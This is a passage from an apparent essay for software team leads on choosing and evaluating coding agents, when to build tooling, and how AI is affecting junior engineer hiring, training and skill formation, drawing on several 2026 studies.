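When a major model comes out, the team should repeat the test on its own tickets. If a person spends half an hour on each of 30 tickets, a round takes about two working days, which is little compared with months of work on the wrong model. The lead can compare the old and new models more clearly by looking only at the tickets where their results differ. Suppose there are ten such tickets and the new model does better on eight. If the two models were equally good, the new one would do better on at least eight of the ten only about 5% of the time.

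Pass rates alone aren't enough to choose a coding agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes by five coding agents with changes by people in real projects, including how much work the code needed after the merge. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from people. A team that switches agents should keep counting reverted and repaired changes for a couple of months afterwards.

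A team also has to decide what to build around the model. If the scripts that split large tickets take three weeks to write and save one week a month, they will have saved as much time as they took to write after three months of use. Suppose better tests, which will still be useful with the next model, take six weeks to write and also save one week a month. The table shows the net gain over the next year, in weeks of work. It assumes that a new model makes the scripts useless after six months if scaling continues steadily, and after three if there is a breakthrough.

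| Choice | Stall | Steady scaling | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the scripts now | +8.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Wait six months, then build them if still needed | +2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Improve the tests now | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |

The tests take twice as much time and are still the better choice in two of the three cases. With the earlier weights of roughly 10% for a stall, 80% for steady progress and 10% for much faster progress, the scripts gain about 2.6 weeks on average and waiting gains 0.2. So waiting half a year for a better model is the worse choice unless the lead is nearly certain that the model will arrive soon.

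A short wait for a known release can be worthwhile. Suppose a new model is due in four weeks and has an even chance of making the scripts unnecessary. If she starts now, she either gains 8.25 weeks over the year or loses 2.75, for an average gain of 2.75 weeks. If she waits for the release, tests it and builds the scripts only if the team still needs them, she gains an average of 3.6 weeks.

The row for tests may be too favorable. A much better agent could write most of the missing tests in an afternoon, so a team that had written them by hand would have wasted some effort. Deciding what the software should do in awkward cases and making the tests run quickly on a clean machine would still be useful.

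Written guidance for agents also varies in value. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested "skills", files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They raised the share of tests passed from 76.59% to 76.93%. General guides to a technology seem to add little, since the model has usually learned it already, and some made results worse because they covered far more than the task needed. In a few cases, skills helped by spelling out a concrete step that agents often missed. It therefore makes sense to document what no model could guess and new human colleagues also need to know, such as why the billing service must never retry a payment.

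At each release, the lead should run the test with and without each workaround and delete those that no longer help. Otherwise she won't notice when an old instruction file makes a new model's work worse, as happened at OpenAI.

Falling prices favour short contracts. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls at least fivefold a year. A team that locks in today's price for three years could be paying 25 times the going rate for the same ability when the third year starts. It also helps to keep tests and instructions in the team's own repository and to test a second supplier's model before it is needed. These steps would have helped customers who depended on Claude Fable 5 in June.

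### What has happened to junior hiring

Some companies have decided that they need fewer new engineers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence, using ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

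Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, without letting more of them go. Employment of young workers also fell in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. This fits the idea that AI replaces the knowledge graduates bring to a job and makes experienced workers' knowledge more valuable.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI spread, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's data. But the gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept widening since interest rates peaked.

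Other research is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and Britain beginning in 2022, which is too early for coding agents to have started the decline. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, found that employment growth in programming-heavy occupations slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release but stayed positive. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in those firms' total staff.

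These results can all be true at once. If juniors make up a tenth of a company's staff and their number falls by a fifth, total staff falls by only 2%, too little for Chen and Stratton to detect. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) can be right about the profession even if it has become much harder to enter.

Anthropic has changed its hiring more than most employers. Since early 2025, the share of juniors among its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Total technical hiring grew, so the number of juniors hired fell less than their share, if it fell at all. But about a fifth of the company's software engineering managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic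 doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company now looks for very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Few employers can copy this, since few can attract as many experienced engineers.

### Are juniors worth more with agents?

The opposite argument is based on who gains most from the tools. Becker and colleagues report that earlier studies tended to find that AI helps less experienced workers more, and Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers. By the delegation rule, an agent also saves the most time for someone who doesn't know the code, and a new engineer is in that position on nearly every ticket.

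A faster junior doesn't necessarily help a team whose review queue is full. Suppose the team gives agents ten tickets a week, and each takes an hour of a senior engineer's time. A junior could draft the specification, run the agent, test the result and fix obvious problems before the senior engineer sees it. If that cuts the senior engineer's time to half an hour per ticket, it frees five hours a week. If mentoring the junior takes four of those hours, the team still gains an hour a week in her first year, not counting her other work. If she only passes on the agent's output, the senior engineer still spends an hour per ticket, and the team loses the four hours spent mentoring her.

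Whether a junior is worth more therefore depends on her judgement, which employers have trouble testing. *A proposal* (2026), a post on the blog Seldo.com, attributes much of the collapse in junior hiring to this problem, because coding interviews test skills that agents now supply. It suggests giving candidates one language model that plays a customer and another to build with, and watching who works out what the customer needs.

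That interview could pass someone who gets good work out of an agent but can't tell when the agent is wrong. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studied 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't police the use of AI. Two people there can submit equally good work even if one has learned much more. Users who showed stronger signs of AI-assisted practice tended to improve more slowly, except those who had reached top contests. The study suggests that tests without AI can identify those who have learned. An interview could include an hour of building with an agent and half an hour of finding a bug without one.

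### Learning with an agent

Experiments support this concern, although they also show that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them.

- Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional engineers learn a new programming library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster.
- A set of trials with 1,222 people found that AI improved their immediate results and lowered their later results without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than about two thirds of the others. The harm fell mainly on those who asked for solutions instead of hints.
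- Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a gain of 0.27 standard deviations on supervised tests without AI, and most of it remained a week later. People who used AI to explain concepts gained most. Those who used it to write their text lost the gain when they had to work alone.

The experiments assigned AI at random, but the participants chose how to use it. The people who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn, so teaching others to do the same might not work as well. In a puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more when asking was easier, and that those who asked for help did worse once they lost it. An agent that is open in the editor all day makes asking for help very easy.

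The results are consistent enough to change how a team trains people. A junior could do one ticket in five without an agent, choosing the ones closest to the code she will later review. On the others, she could write down her own approach before starting the agent, then explain the finished change to a colleague without notes. Both habits slow her down now, but the lead should accept the delay because it prepares her to review code, and should not measure her by the number of tickets she closes.

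### Who will supervise the agents in 2031?

If companies stop training juniors, they will eventually run short of people who can judge an agent's work. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) raises this concern about Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with open-source mentors, and argues that generative AI disrupts this route into the profession and makes mentors matter more. A company gains little by training juniors when others don't, because a junior it trains for four years can leave for a company that trained nobody.

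A team of six senior engineers that loses 10% of them a year would have, on average, 3.5 left after five years. If it has trained nobody, it must hire two or three experienced people, competing with every other company that also trained nobody. Hiring one junior every two years would cover most of the gap, if they stay.

The counterargument is that agents may not need human supervisors by then. On the earlier projections, agents would need between 28 months and nearly four years to reach a 95% success rate on day-long tasks, and a junior hired next summer would need about as long to become a dependable reviewer. If progress follows the faster path, her job will have changed a great deal by the time she has learned it, but her knowledge of the product and its customers will still be useful if she moves to deciding what to build. If progress stalls, she will be one of the few people her age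 who can review agents' work.

A lead can't settle junior hiring with a forecast of next spring's models, and she doesn't need one to hire a single junior. That hire commits the team to a salary and a few hours of mentoring a week, and she can decide on the next one a year later. A team that hires no juniors for five years can't quickly make up the missing experience, however good its forecast is by then.
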